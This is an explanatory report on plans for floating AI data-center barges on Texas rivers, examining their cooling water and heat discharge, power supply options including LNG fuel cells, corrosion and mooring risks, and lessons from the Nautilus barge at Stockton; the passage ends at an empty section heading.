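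"Zero process discharge" can still be true in a narrow sense. American environmental rules define process wastewater as water that has touched materials or products in an industrial process, and they treat cooling water that stays behind the wall of a heat exchanger as a separate category. If the barge adds no chemicals and leaks nothing, it returns the river water warmer but otherwise unchanged. Samsung Heavy could also avoid taking in water by running the freshwater loop through coolers mounted outside the hull, as many smaller ships do. The barge would then discharge no water, but it would still release the same amount of heat into the river.

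The claim about drinking water is easier to accept, at least for cooling. Masanet distinguishes between withdrawal, the water a facility takes from a river or aquifer, and consumption, the part it does not return. He classes floating data centers as once-through systems, which withdraw a great deal of water and return all of it. If the cooling water warmed by 2.2°C, one barge would withdraw about 124 million gallons a day. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* cites a new land data center that reserved 8 million gallons a day of public water capacity for the hottest periods, even with closed-loop liquid cooling. The barge would withdraw over fifteen times that amount, but from the river rather than the public supply.

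The river would still lose some water, because warmer water evaporates faster. If half of the 50 MW of heat eventually left the river through evaporation, the loss would be about 10 liters a second, or 320 million liters a year. Zhang and colleagues calculate that evaporative systems on land use between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, depending on the climate and the coolant temperature. For 50 MW running all year, that is about 170 million to 1.15 billion liters. So the barge would spare the public water supply, but it might not save much water overall compared with an efficient cooling tower.

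Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen told Giella that Texas lacks the water for more data centers. For a once-through barge, the main concern is whether the river keeps flowing strongly enough in a drought, more than how much water the barge uses up. Developers can also avoid evaporation without a river. Oracle (2026) describes closed-loop, non-evaporative chip cooling in the AI data centers it is building on land, including in Texas.

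### Warm water at the intake

The river will be warmest in summer, when the electricity grid is also under strain. If the intake water is at 32°C, which is plausible for a Texas river in August, and each of the two heat exchangers adds 4°C, the coolant would reach the chips at 40°C. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can take water at up to 45°C, according to Zhang and colleagues, so the barge could cool them without chillers, with 5°C to spare.

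A land site in the same weather would have less margin. Masanet's rule of thumb is that a dry cooler, which blows outside air over pipes of warm liquid, can cool the liquid to within 5°C of the air temperature. On a 40°C afternoon it would supply coolant at 45°C, the limit for the Rubin chips. The river's advantage in Texas is therefore greatest on a few very hot days, but a developer has to size the cooling plant for those days.

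River water at 32°C cannot cool the server hall's air to 25°C, the typical supply temperature that Zhang and colleagues use for air-cooled racks, so the barge would need chillers for the heat that the cold plates don't capture. If air carried away 15% of the heat, or 7.5 MW, a chiller that moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity would use 1.5 MW and raise the PUE by 0.03 while running. In its release, Mousterian promises only to eliminate air-cooled chillers, so a barge could still use chillers cooled by river water.

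Algae, bacteria and silt in the water also make cooling harder, because they form a layer on the metal of a heat exchanger that slows heat transfer. The operator then has to pump more water or accept warmer coolant, and there is little margin for either in summer. Mussels can also block intakes and pipes. DatacenterDynamics reports that the Nautilus system uses ultrasonic devices to vibrate the pipes slightly, which makes microbes less likely to settle and avoids the need for chemicals. The vibration may not do much about silt, which Texas rivers carry in large amounts after storms. The usual solution is to install spare heat exchangers and clean them in turn, which takes extra space and money. Chlorine would kill the growth, but adding it to the river water would conflict with the promise of no discharge. Seawater causes more fouling, and its salt can damage electronics if it gets into the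 air on board.

### Fish and the warm plume

A large intake can harm fish by pinning them against the screen or by drawing eggs and larvae through the mesh into the pumps and heat exchangers. Chin and colleagues recommend screens and slow intake speeds to protect young fish. A common American guideline is about 0.15 meters a second through the screen. At that speed, a barge taking in 5.4 cubic meters a second would need about 36 square meters of open screen, compared with 16 for a barge that warmed the water by 5°C. A smaller temperature rise protects fish downstream of the barge, but it requires more water and so exposes more fish to the intake.

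The barge releases a plume of warm water that spreads and cools as it mixes with the river. Chin and colleagues put the discharge from seawater-cooled data centers at 3 to 5°C above the surrounding water, which they consider negligible in the open sea. They are more cautious about enclosed or partly enclosed water, where poor circulation can let heat build up, and they recommend modeling how the heat would disperse before building there. Heat can build up in much the same way in a slow river during a drought.

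The temperature of the river matters as much as the size of the rise. Adding 5°C to water at 15°C is harmless to most warm-water fish, but adding it to water at 32°C gives 37°C, which many of them cannot survive for long. Warmer water also holds less oxygen. Fresh water can hold about 8% less at 35°C than at 30°C, while fish need more because their metabolism speeds up. Scientific American cites a 2022 paper that raised the oxygen problem for underwater data centers. The Chinese operator Hailanyun (also known as HiCloud) says its own are environmentally friendly, citing an assessment of a test pod in the Pearl River. But a test pod is much smaller than a 50 MW barge, and the Pearl is far larger than any river in Texas.

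Power stations have a longer record of this kind of cooling than data centers do. *Long term changes in the quality of the aquatic environment of thermally polluted Lake Licheńskie*, a study of a Polish lake that received water from power stations, reports that plants with once-through cooling typically return water 8 to 12°C warmer than they took it. The study also cites research showing that these discharges warm long stretches of the Mississippi, the Rhine, the Po and other rivers at least part of the time. A barge that warmed its cooling water by 2.2°C would have a much smaller effect at the outlet, and even two barges would release far less heat than a large power station. River temperatures can also limit a plant's operation. In several heatwaves, the French utility EDF has reduced output at nuclear plants on the Rhône and the Garonne to keep those rivers from getting too hot. A data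 center in the same position would have to slow its computers or switch to another form of cooling, and a hyperscaler would want to know how often that might happen before signing a lease.

ABS did no environmental analysis for its concept study, leaving it until someone chose a location. Cho warned more generally that heated cooling water from floating data centers could cause environmental problems. Mousterian prefers sites beside existing power plants, which complicates the local calculation. A gas-fired steam plant producing 500 MW might put about 600 MW of heat into its cooling water, twelve times as much as one barge. If the plant already uses the same river, the barges would add fairly little to the total. But barges downstream of the plant's outlet would take in already warm water, and barges upstream would warm the water that the plant needs.

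## Where the electricity would come from

The Texas barges would take their electricity from the local grid, according to the latest report, which Voltgrid News published on December 1, 2026, citing the Korean outlet Edaily. Two barges drawing 57.5 MW each, including cooling and losses, would need 115 MW. Earlier in the year, Samsung Heavy and its partners described two other arrangements. The barge could moor beside a power plant and take electricity directly from it, or generate its own with solid oxide fuel cells. Samsung Heavy's own fuel cells are unlikely to be ready for the first barge, but that barge could still be moored beside a power plant.

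### How the accounts changed during 2026

Samsung Heavy Industries first promoted a barge it could sell almost anywhere. In its April release, the company advertised on-board generation without naming the technology. Tom's Hardware identified it in June as LNG fuel cells, with a cable from shore as the alternative.

Mousterian wanted to put barges next to existing power plants. Miller reported in May that the first site, in the Houston area, was "fully energized" and would operate behind the meter, drawing power directly from a neighboring plant instead of the public grid. The two companies kept this plan when they announced their engineering contract in August. According to Dallas Innovates, they wanted the pilot to show that mooring beside existing plants could bring computing into service faster.

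The grid connection reported in December differs from both plans. The project still lacked that connection, which is hard to reconcile with a site that was "fully energized" in May. Samsung Heavy and Mousterian may have changed sites, or the power plant in Houston may have been running without an agreement to supply the barges. The two accounts could also describe the same site, since a barge beside a power plant can buy electricity through the grid. Neither company has explained the difference.

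### Connecting a barge to the grid

One data center barge would need about five times as much power as a large cruise ship plugged in at port, which draws roughly 10 to 12 MW. A transmission line, typically at 138,000 volts in Texas, would bring the power to a substation near the bank. Transformers there would lower the voltage, and flexible cables would carry the current to the barge, with enough slack for the river to rise and fall. Transformers on board would lower the voltage again for the servers.

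The choice of voltage for the crossing affects how many cables the barge needs. For the three-phase supply that heavy equipment uses, and ignoring small corrections:

current = power / (√3 × voltage)

Delivering 57.5 MW takes about 960 amperes at 34,500 volts and about 2,400 at 13,800 volts. A flexible cable of manageable thickness carries several hundred amperes, so the lower voltage would require a much larger bundle of cables between the bank and the hull. A hyperscaler would also want a second set on a separate route in case a boat or flood damaged the first. Cho, the Hanbat National University professor, told Bloomberg that power and communication lines still have to come from land.

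If the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes while backup generators start. Supplying 50 MW for five minutes takes about 4.2 megawatt-hours of battery capacity. Most data centers on land use diesel generators. For a barge, they could sit on board or on the bank. Running the whole barge for a day would take about 345,000 liters of diesel, if each liter yields 4 kilowatt-hours. Samsung Heavy has not said what backup the Texas barges would have.

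The main limit is whether the local grid has 115 MW to spare. If it does not, the utility has to strengthen its lines or substations, and large transformers have recently taken two years or more to arrive. With that wait, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive too late for the project to begin commercial service by mid-2028, as planned. Texas also has extra rules for very large users. These constraints make a site that already has a substation, as old power plants usually do, much more attractive.

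### Drawing on a power plant next door

In a behind-the-meter arrangement, the barge's cable connects on the power plant's side of the meter that records what the plant sends to the grid. The equipment is much the same as for a grid connection, but the cable can be short and the plant's existing switchyard can provide some of the equipment. The developer may avoid waiting for new transmission lines because the electricity would not use them.

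Mousterian's Houston site is next to a combined-cycle gas plant, Dallas Innovates reported. A gas turbine in this type of plant drives one generator, and its hot exhaust boils water for a steam turbine that drives another. This uses gas efficiently, but the plant has to stop for maintenance and occasionally breaks down. If it were out of service for 10% of the year, one barge would need another power source for about 36 days. Diesel generators could in theory cover that, but they would burn more than 12 million liters of fuel.

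A plant with several turbines could keep one running while engineers work on another. Otherwise the barge needs backup power from the grid, and the grid operator must be able to supply all 57.5 MW whenever the plant stops. Backup during weeks of maintenance may therefore require much of the grid connection that the developer hoped to avoid. A tenant that could shut down or move its work elsewhere would need less backup, but many of a hyperscaler's customers expect uninterrupted service.

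### "Stranded baseload generation"

Min Suh, Mousterian's chief executive, said in August that the company could "reach power that land-based development cannot" by locating next to "existing stranded baseload generation". Baseload plants run steadily for most of the day and night, which suits a data center's fairly steady demand. Suh did not explain why the generation was stranded.

A plant's output can be stranded when the transmission lines out of the area are full, so the plant has to run below capacity even though customers elsewhere would buy more. This often happens to wind and solar farms in West Texas. Output can also be stranded when a plant's main customer, such as a neighboring factory, closes. People in the industry sometimes use "stranded" more loosely for a plant that could run more often but not at a profit, because other plants sell electricity for less.

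Full transmission lines are unlikely to explain unused capacity at a gas plant in Houston, because the plant is close to its customers and the city uses more electricity than it produces, importing the rest from other parts of Texas. The plant may still have unused capacity on mild nights, when demand is low and wind power is cheap, but that would not provide a steady 115 MW that nobody else can use.

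Whether the barges would take power from other customers depends on the hour. Suppose a 500 MW plant is running at 300 MW on a mild night. It can raise its output to 415 MW to supply two barges and still send 300 MW to the grid. On a hot August evening, after solar output has fallen, the same plant might already be selling all 500 MW. With the barges connected, only 385 MW would reach the grid, and other plants would have to replace the missing 115 MW. Those plants usually cost more to run, so prices would rise for everyone. If no other plant had spare capacity, the grid would be 115 MW short.

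This makes it hard to accept the claim, which Miller reported, that the Houston project would have "no impact on ratepayers". The barges might well not need new transmission lines, which ratepayers would otherwise help pay for. But they would still compete with ratepayers for electricity at the busiest times, unless they switched to their own generators or slowed their computers. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen told Giella that Texas does not have the electricity for more data centers. That is too broad, because the grid has spare capacity when demand is low, such as on a mild night in April, but the concern is reasonable for the few hours a year when the grid is close to its limit. Mousterian could address it by naming the plant and publishing how much of its capacity goes unused in those hours.

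Suh's claim that land-based developers cannot reach this power is also too broad. In 2024, Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two utilities objected to a plan to increase the power it took directly from the plant, arguing that other customers would have to pay for grid services the data center used. Federal regulators rejected the plan, and the plant's owner later agreed with Amazon to supply the campus through the grid. Most of Texas is outside those regulators' authority, but the same dispute over who pays could arise there. A barge has a real advantage only where a power plant has a waterfront and no free land beside it.

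### How the fuel cells would work

With fuel cells, a barge would not need electricity from the grid or a neighboring plant. 류 (2026) describes the basic equipment in *삼성重, 선박·데이터센터용 연료전지 개발…日 모리무라와 협력*. Each cell contains a solid ceramic layer, and manufacturers stack many cells to get a useful voltage and output. A complete power system also needs equipment to supply the fuel and manage the heat.

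On a barge, a heater would turn the LNG back into gas. Steam then breaks the gas into hydrogen and carbon monoxide, often inside the hot fuel cell stack. On the other side of the ceramic, oxygen from the air picks up electrons and becomes ions. At roughly 700°C, the ceramic lets these ions through, and they react with the fuel to form water and carbon dioxide. The reaction releases the electrons, which power the servers as they flow through a circuit back to the oxygen.

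Unlike engines, the cells don't burn fuel, so they produce very little nitrogen oxide pollution. They also convert more of the fuel's energy into electricity. But they take hours to heat up and wear out faster if operators keep starting and stopping them, so they are a poor choice for emergency power. They also respond slowly to changes in demand. Thousands of AI chips working on one task can raise or lower their power use almost together, so batteries would have to absorb those swings.

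The barge could carry spare stacks so that crews could repair a few while the rest kept running. The spares would not help if the LNG supply failed, so a tenant would probably also want a shore cable or some engines that could run on another fuel.

### How much LNG a barge would use

Samsung Heavy has not published the efficiency of its planned cells. A figure of 60% is near the upper end of what manufacturers quote for new ones. Treating LNG as pure methane, which releases 50 million joules per kilogram, the daily fuel use is:

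LNG per day = power × seconds in a day / (efficiency × energy per kilogram)

At 57.5 MW, one barge would use about 165 tonnes of fuel a day (57.5 × 86,400 / (0.60 × 50) = 165,600 kilograms), and two would use about 330 tonnes. If the fuel cells' efficiency fell from 60% to 55% as they aged, one barge would use about 180 tonnes a day. Gas engines with an efficiency of 50% would need about 200 tonnes.

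A cubic meter of LNG weighs about 450 kilograms, so 165 tonnes takes up about 370 cubic meters. Samsung Heavy has not given the tank size either. The table shows how often a supply vessel would have to deliver fuel for three plausible sizes, if the operator used all the fuel before refilling.

| Usable tank volume | Days of fuel for one barge | Deliveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 m³ | 7 | 54 |
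| 5,000 m³ | 14 | 27 |
| 10,000 m³ | 27 | 13 |

To keep a week of fuel in reserve, an operator would have to refill the 5,000-cubic-meter tank about every six and a half days. These tank sizes are practical, since some large container ships carry more than 18,000 cubic meters of LNG as fuel. On an inland river, delivering the fuel could be harder than storing it, because the water may be too shallow or the bridges too low for a supply vessel. Trucks carrying 18 tonnes each would instead have to make nine or ten deliveries a day.

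In Texas, a pipeline would usually make more sense than LNG. Solid oxide fuel cells can run on ordinary natural gas, and cooling it into a liquid uses energy and adds cost. LNG is more useful for a barge offshore or in a country with few gas pipelines, but the barge would then depend on regular fuel deliveries instead of the grid.

### Carbon dioxide

Each tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whether it burns in an engine or reacts in a fuel cell. A barge using 165 tonnes of methane a day would therefore emit about 455 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, or 166,000 tonnes a year. That is 0.33 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, close to the recent average on the Texas grid, which combines gas and coal with a lot of wind, solar and nuclear power. Producing, liquefying and shipping the gas would add to the total.

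Fuel cells would still be cleaner than gas engines, which use more fuel and let some methane escape unburned. Fuel cells also keep the fuel apart from most of the air, so the carbon dioxide in their exhaust can be highly concentrated and therefore easier to capture. In March 2025, DNV (2025) announced a project with two HD Hyundai group companies to develop and test capture equipment for solid oxide fuel cells on ships. Capturing 90% of one barge's carbon dioxide would leave the operator with about 410 tonnes a day to store and take away, more than twice the weight of the LNG coming in.

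### Why fuel cells are unlikely on the first barge

Fuel cells at sea have so far been much smaller. The cruise ship MSC World Europa, which entered service in 2022, carries a 150-kilowatt solid oxide demonstration unit that runs on LNG. A 57.5 MW barge would need nearly 400 times that output. Viking ordered a system of about 6 MW, about a tenth of what the barge needs, for its cruise ship Viking Libra, due for delivery in late 2026. That system uses a different kind of cell and runs on hydrogen.

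Samsung Heavy was preparing to use solid oxide fuel cells on ships before it turned to data centers. In May 2025 it announced plans to demonstrate an LNG carrier equipped with them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy Industries to Demonstrate LNG Carrier Powered by Fuel Cell* (2025). Eighteen months later it was still preparing to test the technology on a large container ship, as was HD Hyundai, according to 이's *선박용 연료전지 상용화 경쟁···한화는 승인, 삼성·HD현대는 실증 준비* (2026).

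Samsung Heavy signed its MOU with Morimura on November 9, 2026, and they aim to develop large fuel-cell systems by 2028. 류 reports that Morimura will supply the cells and stacks, while Samsung Heavy designs and integrates the system and brings it to market. The data center is also due in 2028, so even if the joint work finished on time, it would leave little or no time to build the system at full size, get it approved and install it.

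Samsung Heavy could instead buy fuel cells that are already on the market. In 2024, the American manufacturer Bloom Energy agreed to supply the utility AEP with up to a gigawatt of solid oxide fuel cells for data centers. A barge on a calm river is more like those sites than like a ship crossing an ocean, so the much larger installations on land are evidence that 57.5 MW is technically possible. But Samsung Heavy has not announced such a purchase for Texas, where the grid connection would make the cells unnecessary for routine power.

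### Floating reactors as a long-term option

Samsung Heavy also sees small nuclear reactors as a long-term option. ABS approved its floating plant with two South Korean SMART100 reactors in principle in December 2025, but the plant was still at the conceptual design stage in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Korean-US partnership for floating SMR platform*. That month, Samsung Heavy signed an MOU with the American engineering company Sargent & Lundy to develop a platform that could take several types of reactor, according to Samsung Heavy Industries' *SHI SIGNS MOU to Advance FSMR Development with Leading Nuclear Plant Design* (2026). The agreement includes help with licensing.

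Samsung Heavy planned to commercialize an earlier design for a floating nuclear plant, using molten salt reactors, by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean partnership to develop SMR-powered ships*. Its newer platform was still a concept in mid-2026, so nuclear power can't realistically supply any of the electricity for a data center due in 2028.

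## Salt, motion and storms

Server makers design their machines for clean, dry rooms on solid ground. Samsung Heavy Industries announced its joint project with Supermicro in June and listed four hazards for servers on the water: vibration, tilt, salty air and rapid changes in humidity. Shipbuilders already know how to control most of these on a calm river. Floods, drifting vessels and damage to the lines from shore are harder to deal with, and their risk depends on the site, which Samsung Heavy has not named.

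### Salt and damp air

Salt does most of its damage when it is wet. Above a certain humidity, salt dust absorbs water from the air and turns into a conductive film that corrodes metal and lets current leak between contacts. Lenovo's *Particulate contamination* requires this threshold to be above 60% relative humidity for any dust in a data center, so that the dust stays dry in normal conditions. A Dell manual, available as ManualsLib's *Particulate contamination specifications*, requires it to be below 60%, which is probably a mistake because it would allow only the dust that gets wet most easily.

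Pure table salt meets Lenovo's requirement because it stays dry up to about 75% humidity. But sea salt also contains magnesium chloride, which becomes wet at about 33%. Drying the server hall to 50% humidity would not make sea salt safe, so the barge has to keep it out.

Supermicro's *General Data Center Environmental Specifications* calls for air free of corrosive dust and intake filters rated MERV 11 or better. A MERV 11 filter has to catch at least 65% of particles between 1 and 3 micrometers across, so up to about a third of the salt in that size range could get through. Near the coast, Samsung Heavy would need finer filters or less outside air. Liquid cooling makes it easier to use less outside air, because the hall can recirculate most of its air. It needs only enough fresh air for the staff and to keep indoor pressure slightly above outdoor pressure, so that air leaks out rather than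 in.

Supermicro also limits corrosion to 300 ångströms (30 nanometers) a month on copper and 200 on silver. Operators can check this by leaving small strips of each metal in the hall for a month and measuring the corrosion. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, uses the same limits. According to its *Completed Research RP 1755* (2020), equipment should not fail early if corrosion stays below them and the temperature and humidity are within the recommended range. The Dell manual specifies measurements at 50% humidity or less, so a good result in dry weather would not prove the hall is safe in damp weather.

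Moving away from the sea doesn't remove every source of corrosion. ASHRAE published *Gaseous and particulate contamination limits for data centers* after failures rose at data centers with sulfur gases in the air. The gases corroded silver in components and made copper corrosion creep across circuit boards, where it can short-circuit neighboring conductors. Refineries and chemical plants line much of the Houston Ship Channel, so a barge there might need chemical filters for sulfur as well as fine filters for salt.

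Rapid changes in humidity are dangerous mainly because they can cause condensation. Air at 32°C and 70% humidity, ordinary summer weather in Houston, leaves water on any surface colder than about 26°C. If someone left an outside door open, water could condense on equipment in a hall kept at 25°C. Coolant at 40°C would keep the pipes to the racks dry in August, but the colder air-conditioning pipes would need insulation. In spring, when the air can turn humid while the river is still cold, the operator could pump less river water to keep the coolant warm enough to prevent condensation.

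Damp salt can also damage the power equipment. It lets current leak across the surface of an insulator, which can char the insulation until an arc forms. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Excerpt from ABS Rules Developed for Switchboard Manufacturers* (2026) therefore requires moisture-resistant insulation and sets minimum distances between live parts. For equipment rated between 251 and 690 volts, the standard minimum is 25 millimeters along the insulation and 20 through the air. These rules apply to switchboards for essential services on offshore units and would not normally cover a tenant's server racks.

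Salt can eat small, deep pits into stainless steel on the river side of the cooling system. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Rules for Building and Classing Steel Vessels for Service on Rivers* (2025) bar several common grades of stainless steel from pipes where seawater may stand still or flow at less than 1 meter a second. Brackish water in a spare heat exchanger would stand still for weeks at a time. Rivers near the Texas coast are often brackish, so even a river barge might need more expensive metals.

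### Vibration and tilt

Pumps, generators and passing tugs make a hull vibrate. Over months, vibration can loosen bolts, crack solder and rub the plating off electrical contacts. The bare metal then corrodes, which raises the contact's resistance and makes it heat up. The American Bureau of Shipping requires locking devices on all nuts and connections in switchboards.

Liquid cooling adds many more joints that could work loose. An Nvidia GB300 rack has 27 liquid-cooled trays, each with one coupling for incoming coolant and one for outgoing. A barge with 320 of these racks would have about 17,000 couplings, not counting joints in the larger pipes. The American Bureau of Shipping tells builders of river vessels not to put pipe joints over or near switchboards unless something stops leaks from reaching the switchboards. Inside an AI rack, coolant and live conductors are centimeters apart, so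 the barge would need leak detectors and valves that can shut off coolant to one rack at a time.

*Inclination of the vessel*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires electrical equipment needed for a vessel's safety to work with the vessel leaning steadily 15° to one side, rolling 22.5°, or tilted 7.5° toward the bow or stern. Emergency equipment must work at a steady lean of 22.5° and a tilt of 10° toward either end. Classification societies use similar figures. The rule sets no specific angles for the servers and requires only that their design suit the location.

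Servers would have problems well before the tilt reached 22.5°. A GB300 rack is about 60 centimeters wide and 2.2 meters tall and weighs about 1.4 tonnes. If its center of gravity is halfway up, an unsecured rack would fall over sideways at about 15°. Bolting the racks to the deck would prevent that, but the tilt could still let air into a coolant pump through its reservoir, and the chips would then overheat quickly.

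A barge on a calm river should stay far below these angles because it is so wide. A 10,000-tonne barge that is 100 meters long and 30 meters wide, with its center of gravity 8 meters above the bottom of the hull, would lean only a little more than 1° even if the yard put all 320 racks on one side. A serious tilt is more likely to come from an accident, such as a collision that floods part of the hull, or from running aground on a sloping riverbed when the water falls in a drought.

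### What Supermicro is supposed to test

In the joint project, Supermicro tests servers in river and marine conditions while Samsung Heavy works on position control and seals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*, the question is whether AI hardware can tolerate these conditions for several years. The companies have not described the tests in detail, and neither appears to have published results by early December 2026.

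A convincing trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of servers on land fail in a year and the river doubles that to 10%. With 100 servers in each place, Supermicro would expect five failures on land and ten on the barge, a difference that could easily be chance. With 500 in each place, it would expect 25 and 50, a difference much less likely to be chance. But 500 GB300 servers fill about 28 racks and draw nearly 4 MW, so Supermicro may rely on smaller trials and on laboratory tests with salt spray and vibrating platforms. The laboratory tests can find weak parts quickly, but they are less reliable for predicting failures after four or five years on a barge.

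Even a trial that began the day the companies signed the agreement would have run for only about two years by the target date for commercial service. Underwater trials do not establish how well servers would hold up on a floating platform. PierNext's *Marine data centers* reports that Microsoft's submerged servers had one-eighth as many problems as servers on land, but they ran in a sealed vessel with no staff, and the article notes that floating centers may be more exposed to waves, wind and currents.

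The corrosion rate inside a floating server hall would be a useful first result. ASHRAE's *Achieving high reliability energy efficiency in data center design operations* recommends that all data centers measure corrosion with copper and silver strips. Supermicro could do this within a month, and a hyperscaler could compare the result directly with its own sites.

### Holding the barge in place

Samsung Heavy has experience with keeping vessels in position from its drillships, which use computer-controlled thrusters to stay over a well. A barge beside a riverbank is more likely to need strong piles in the riverbed. Collars around the piles would let the hull rise and fall with the water but stop it from drifting. Samsung Heavy has not said which system it would use in Texas.

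The force of moving water or wind is roughly:

force = ½ × density × area × speed²

The table applies this formula to the same 100-meter barge, assuming the hull extends 3.3 meters below the water and the hull and server hall together rise 15 meters above it.

| Condition | Approximate force on the moorings |
|---|---|
| Normal current of 1 m/s against the bow | 50 kilonewtons (5 tonnes) |
| Flood current of 3 m/s against the bow | 450 kilonewtons (46 tonnes) |
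| Flood current of 3 m/s against the side | 1,500 kilonewtons (150 tonnes) |
| Hurricane wind of 50 m/s against the side | 2,250 kilonewtons (230 tonnes) |

The force of a current rises with the square of its speed, so a current three times as fast pushes nine times as hard. If one mooring failed in a flood and the barge swung across the river, the load on the remaining moorings would more than triple. Logs and other debris caught against the hull would add to the load. Engineers can design piles for these loads, but the river has to be chosen first because they need measurements of its bed and a history of its floods.

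Other vessels can do more damage than the current. A loaded river barge weighing 1,800 tonnes and drifting at 2 meters a second carries 3.6 million joules. Stopping it within a meter would take an average force of 3,600 kilonewtons, more than any load in the table. A data center on a busy waterway would need separate piles or fenders upstream to absorb the impact before a vessel reached the hull.

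That risk is familiar around Houston. In September 2019, rain from Tropical Storm Imelda swelled the San Jacinto River, and nine barges broke loose from their moorings east of the city. At least two struck the Interstate 10 bridge, and officials closed the highway. Imelda never became a hurricane, and the barges were on a river, not the open coast.

### Why Samsung Heavy prefers a river

Kim Kyung-hee told Bloomberg, in an interview that Slashdot excerpted, that hurricanes were the reason for choosing inland waterways in Texas. A river or a site behind a breakwater would protect the barge from most of the waves that make a vessel roll at sea, and a river well away from the coast would also have less salt in the air.

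A breakwater stops waves much better than it stops a storm surge, the rise in sea level that occurs when a hurricane pushes water ashore. The surge can flow through the harbor entrance or, if it is high enough, over the breakwater. Surges also travel up rivers and bays. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, surveyors found a high-water mark of 17.5 feet (5.3 meters) about ten nautical miles inland in Chambers County, east of Houston, according to the National Hurricane Center's report on the storm. A barge moored to piles that ended below that level could float off the top of them.

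Mousterian seems more willing to build near the coast. Min Suh told Dallas Innovates that the company was looking mainly at Houston and elsewhere on the Texas Gulf Coast for future projects. The two positions are compatible if the first barges go to a sheltered river near Houston, whose port is about 50 miles by ship channel from the open Gulf. They are harder to reconcile for later sites on the coast itself, unless substantial breakwaters protect those sites.

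Samsung Heavy may not be able to move the barge very far inland. Most Texas rivers are too shallow for large vessels beyond their lower reaches, and a tall server hall might not fit under the bridges. A barge that arrives fully assembled from South Korea is therefore likely to end up within a few dozen miles of the coast. A river site there would be protected from ocean waves but not necessarily from storm surge, and heavy rain can flood the river at any time of year.

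Floodwater that would ruin the ground floor of a data center on land would lift a barge, if the moorings held. Giella reports that the American Bureau of Shipping lists reduced exposure to grid outages and natural disasters among the benefits of offshore data centers. The claim about outages does not fit the Texas plan well, because the barges would depend on the local grid.

The substation and fiber-optic connections would be on the bank, while the barge would rise and fall with the river. Texas rivers can rise by 10 meters or more in a major flood, so the cables would need a long hinged bridge or a lot of slack, and the substation would have to stand above the highest expected water. Debris could still cut the cables, and a surge could damage two fiber routes at once if both crossed the same stretch of bank. If the grid failed for a week after a hurricane, one barge's backup generators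 would need about 2.4 million liters of diesel, which trucks might not be able to deliver while the roads were flooded.

Mobility is one of the selling points of a floating data center, and tugs could in principle tow the barge to safety before a storm. But the operator would first have to shut down the servers and disconnect the power and fiber, then reconnect and test everything afterward. A hyperscaler would probably prefer moorings and shore connections that can survive the storm.

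## What other data centers on the water have shown

Nautilus Data Technologies has run a data center on a river barge in California since 2021. It is about an eighth the size of the one Samsung Heavy plans. The barge attracted tenants, but Nautilus never built a second one. Microsoft and the Chinese company HiCloud put their servers in sealed capsules on the seabed, which have little in common with a barge where people work. The larger floating projects are still plans, and one has an earlier target date than Samsung Heavy's.

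### The barge at Stockton

The Nautilus barge floats in the Port of Stockton, in a dredged ship channel on the San Joaquin River well inland from San Francisco. It is 230 feet (70 meters) long and 55 feet (17 meters) wide, according to the California State Lands Commission's *Staff Report C50* (2018). Its four server halls have 6.5 MW of critical IT capacity.

Nautilus's hull dates from 1969 and used to carry rock between California and Hawaii. Buying a used hull was a mistake, according to *Floating a new idea*, the trade publication DatacenterDynamics' account of a 2022 visit. Rob Pfleging, now Nautilus's chief executive, told the magazine that the company spent about twice as much on refurbishing the old barge as a new one would have cost. The hull's shape also forced Nautilus to put power equipment in the same halls as customers' servers. The company had expected to save steel and paperwork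 by reusing a barge. California requires a permit for a new platform that shades the riverbed, and a used barge already has one. Nautilus's experience supports Samsung Heavy's decision to build a new hull, and it should worry the companies that plan to convert old ships.

Samsung Heavy could copy some of the design. The hull has 13 watertight compartments and would sink only if five of them flooded. Even then, the barge would settle on the riverbed with its servers above water. According to Maritime Professional's *Inside the Data Barge* (2021), the coolant loop in the server halls runs at about half a bar below atmospheric pressure, so a broken hose sucks in air instead of spraying water over the electronics. That would be useful on a barge with thousands of coolant couplings. With cold plates, though, the system would have to remove the air quickly, because a chip behind an air bubble overheats.

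Nautilus kept the diesel generators, their fuel and the control room on land. Its cables and gangway rise and fall with a tide of about three and a half feet (1.1 meters), but in Texas they might have to rise with a flood of 10 meters or more.

The Stockton barge is weaker evidence about AI hardware. It has room for 440 racks, which would average about 15 kilowatts each at full capacity. Nautilus Data Technologies' *Stockton 1 Data Center* advertises up to 55 kilowatts for the larger cabinets, and more with liquid cooling. An Nvidia GB300 rack draws up to 140 kilowatts. River water can remove that heat too, but the barge would need much larger pipes, pumps and heat exchangers for each square meter of floor.

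### Cost and efficiency

Nautilus does not seem to have published what the barge cost, but the data center and its facilities on shore probably cost more than $45 million in total, or about $7 million per megawatt. In April 2023, Nautilus sought California's consent to pledge its river lease as security for a loan of up to $43.8 million. The loan was to refinance "a portion of the costs" of building the data center and shore facilities, according to the California State Lands Commission's *Staff Report 35* (2023). Nautilus later put the site up for sale at $45 million, which the listing, Showcase's *1002 Embarcadero*, described as below replacement cost.

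Orion Energy Partners, an investment firm, agreed to provide $100 million in 2020. Sverdlik (2020) reported in *Nautilus Nets Funding* that the money was for finishing the barge and building other data centers, so the figure is not the price of the barge.

The advertised PUE is 1.15 "regardless of season or weather", but neither the company's specifications nor the sale listing gives the load or the measurement period. Both matter, because pumps, lighting and power equipment use some electricity however few servers are running, so a half-empty data center usually has a worse PUE than a full one. In *Visionary Design, Revolutionary Infrastructure*, Nautilus Data Technologies also claims a PUE of 1.05 for a prototype it built in 2015, so the commercial barge is less efficient than the prototype by the company's own figures.

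Some claims about the barge cannot be literally true. Industry Insider — California's *For Stockton Data Barge, It's All About Colocation, Colocation, Colocation* lists it as 80% more energy efficient than a data center on land, but computers use most of the electricity in any reasonably modern data center, and cooling them with river water doesn't reduce that use. Maritime Professional gives a similar figure, 75%, but only for cooling, which is believable when the comparison is with older air conditioning.

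### What the river permits show

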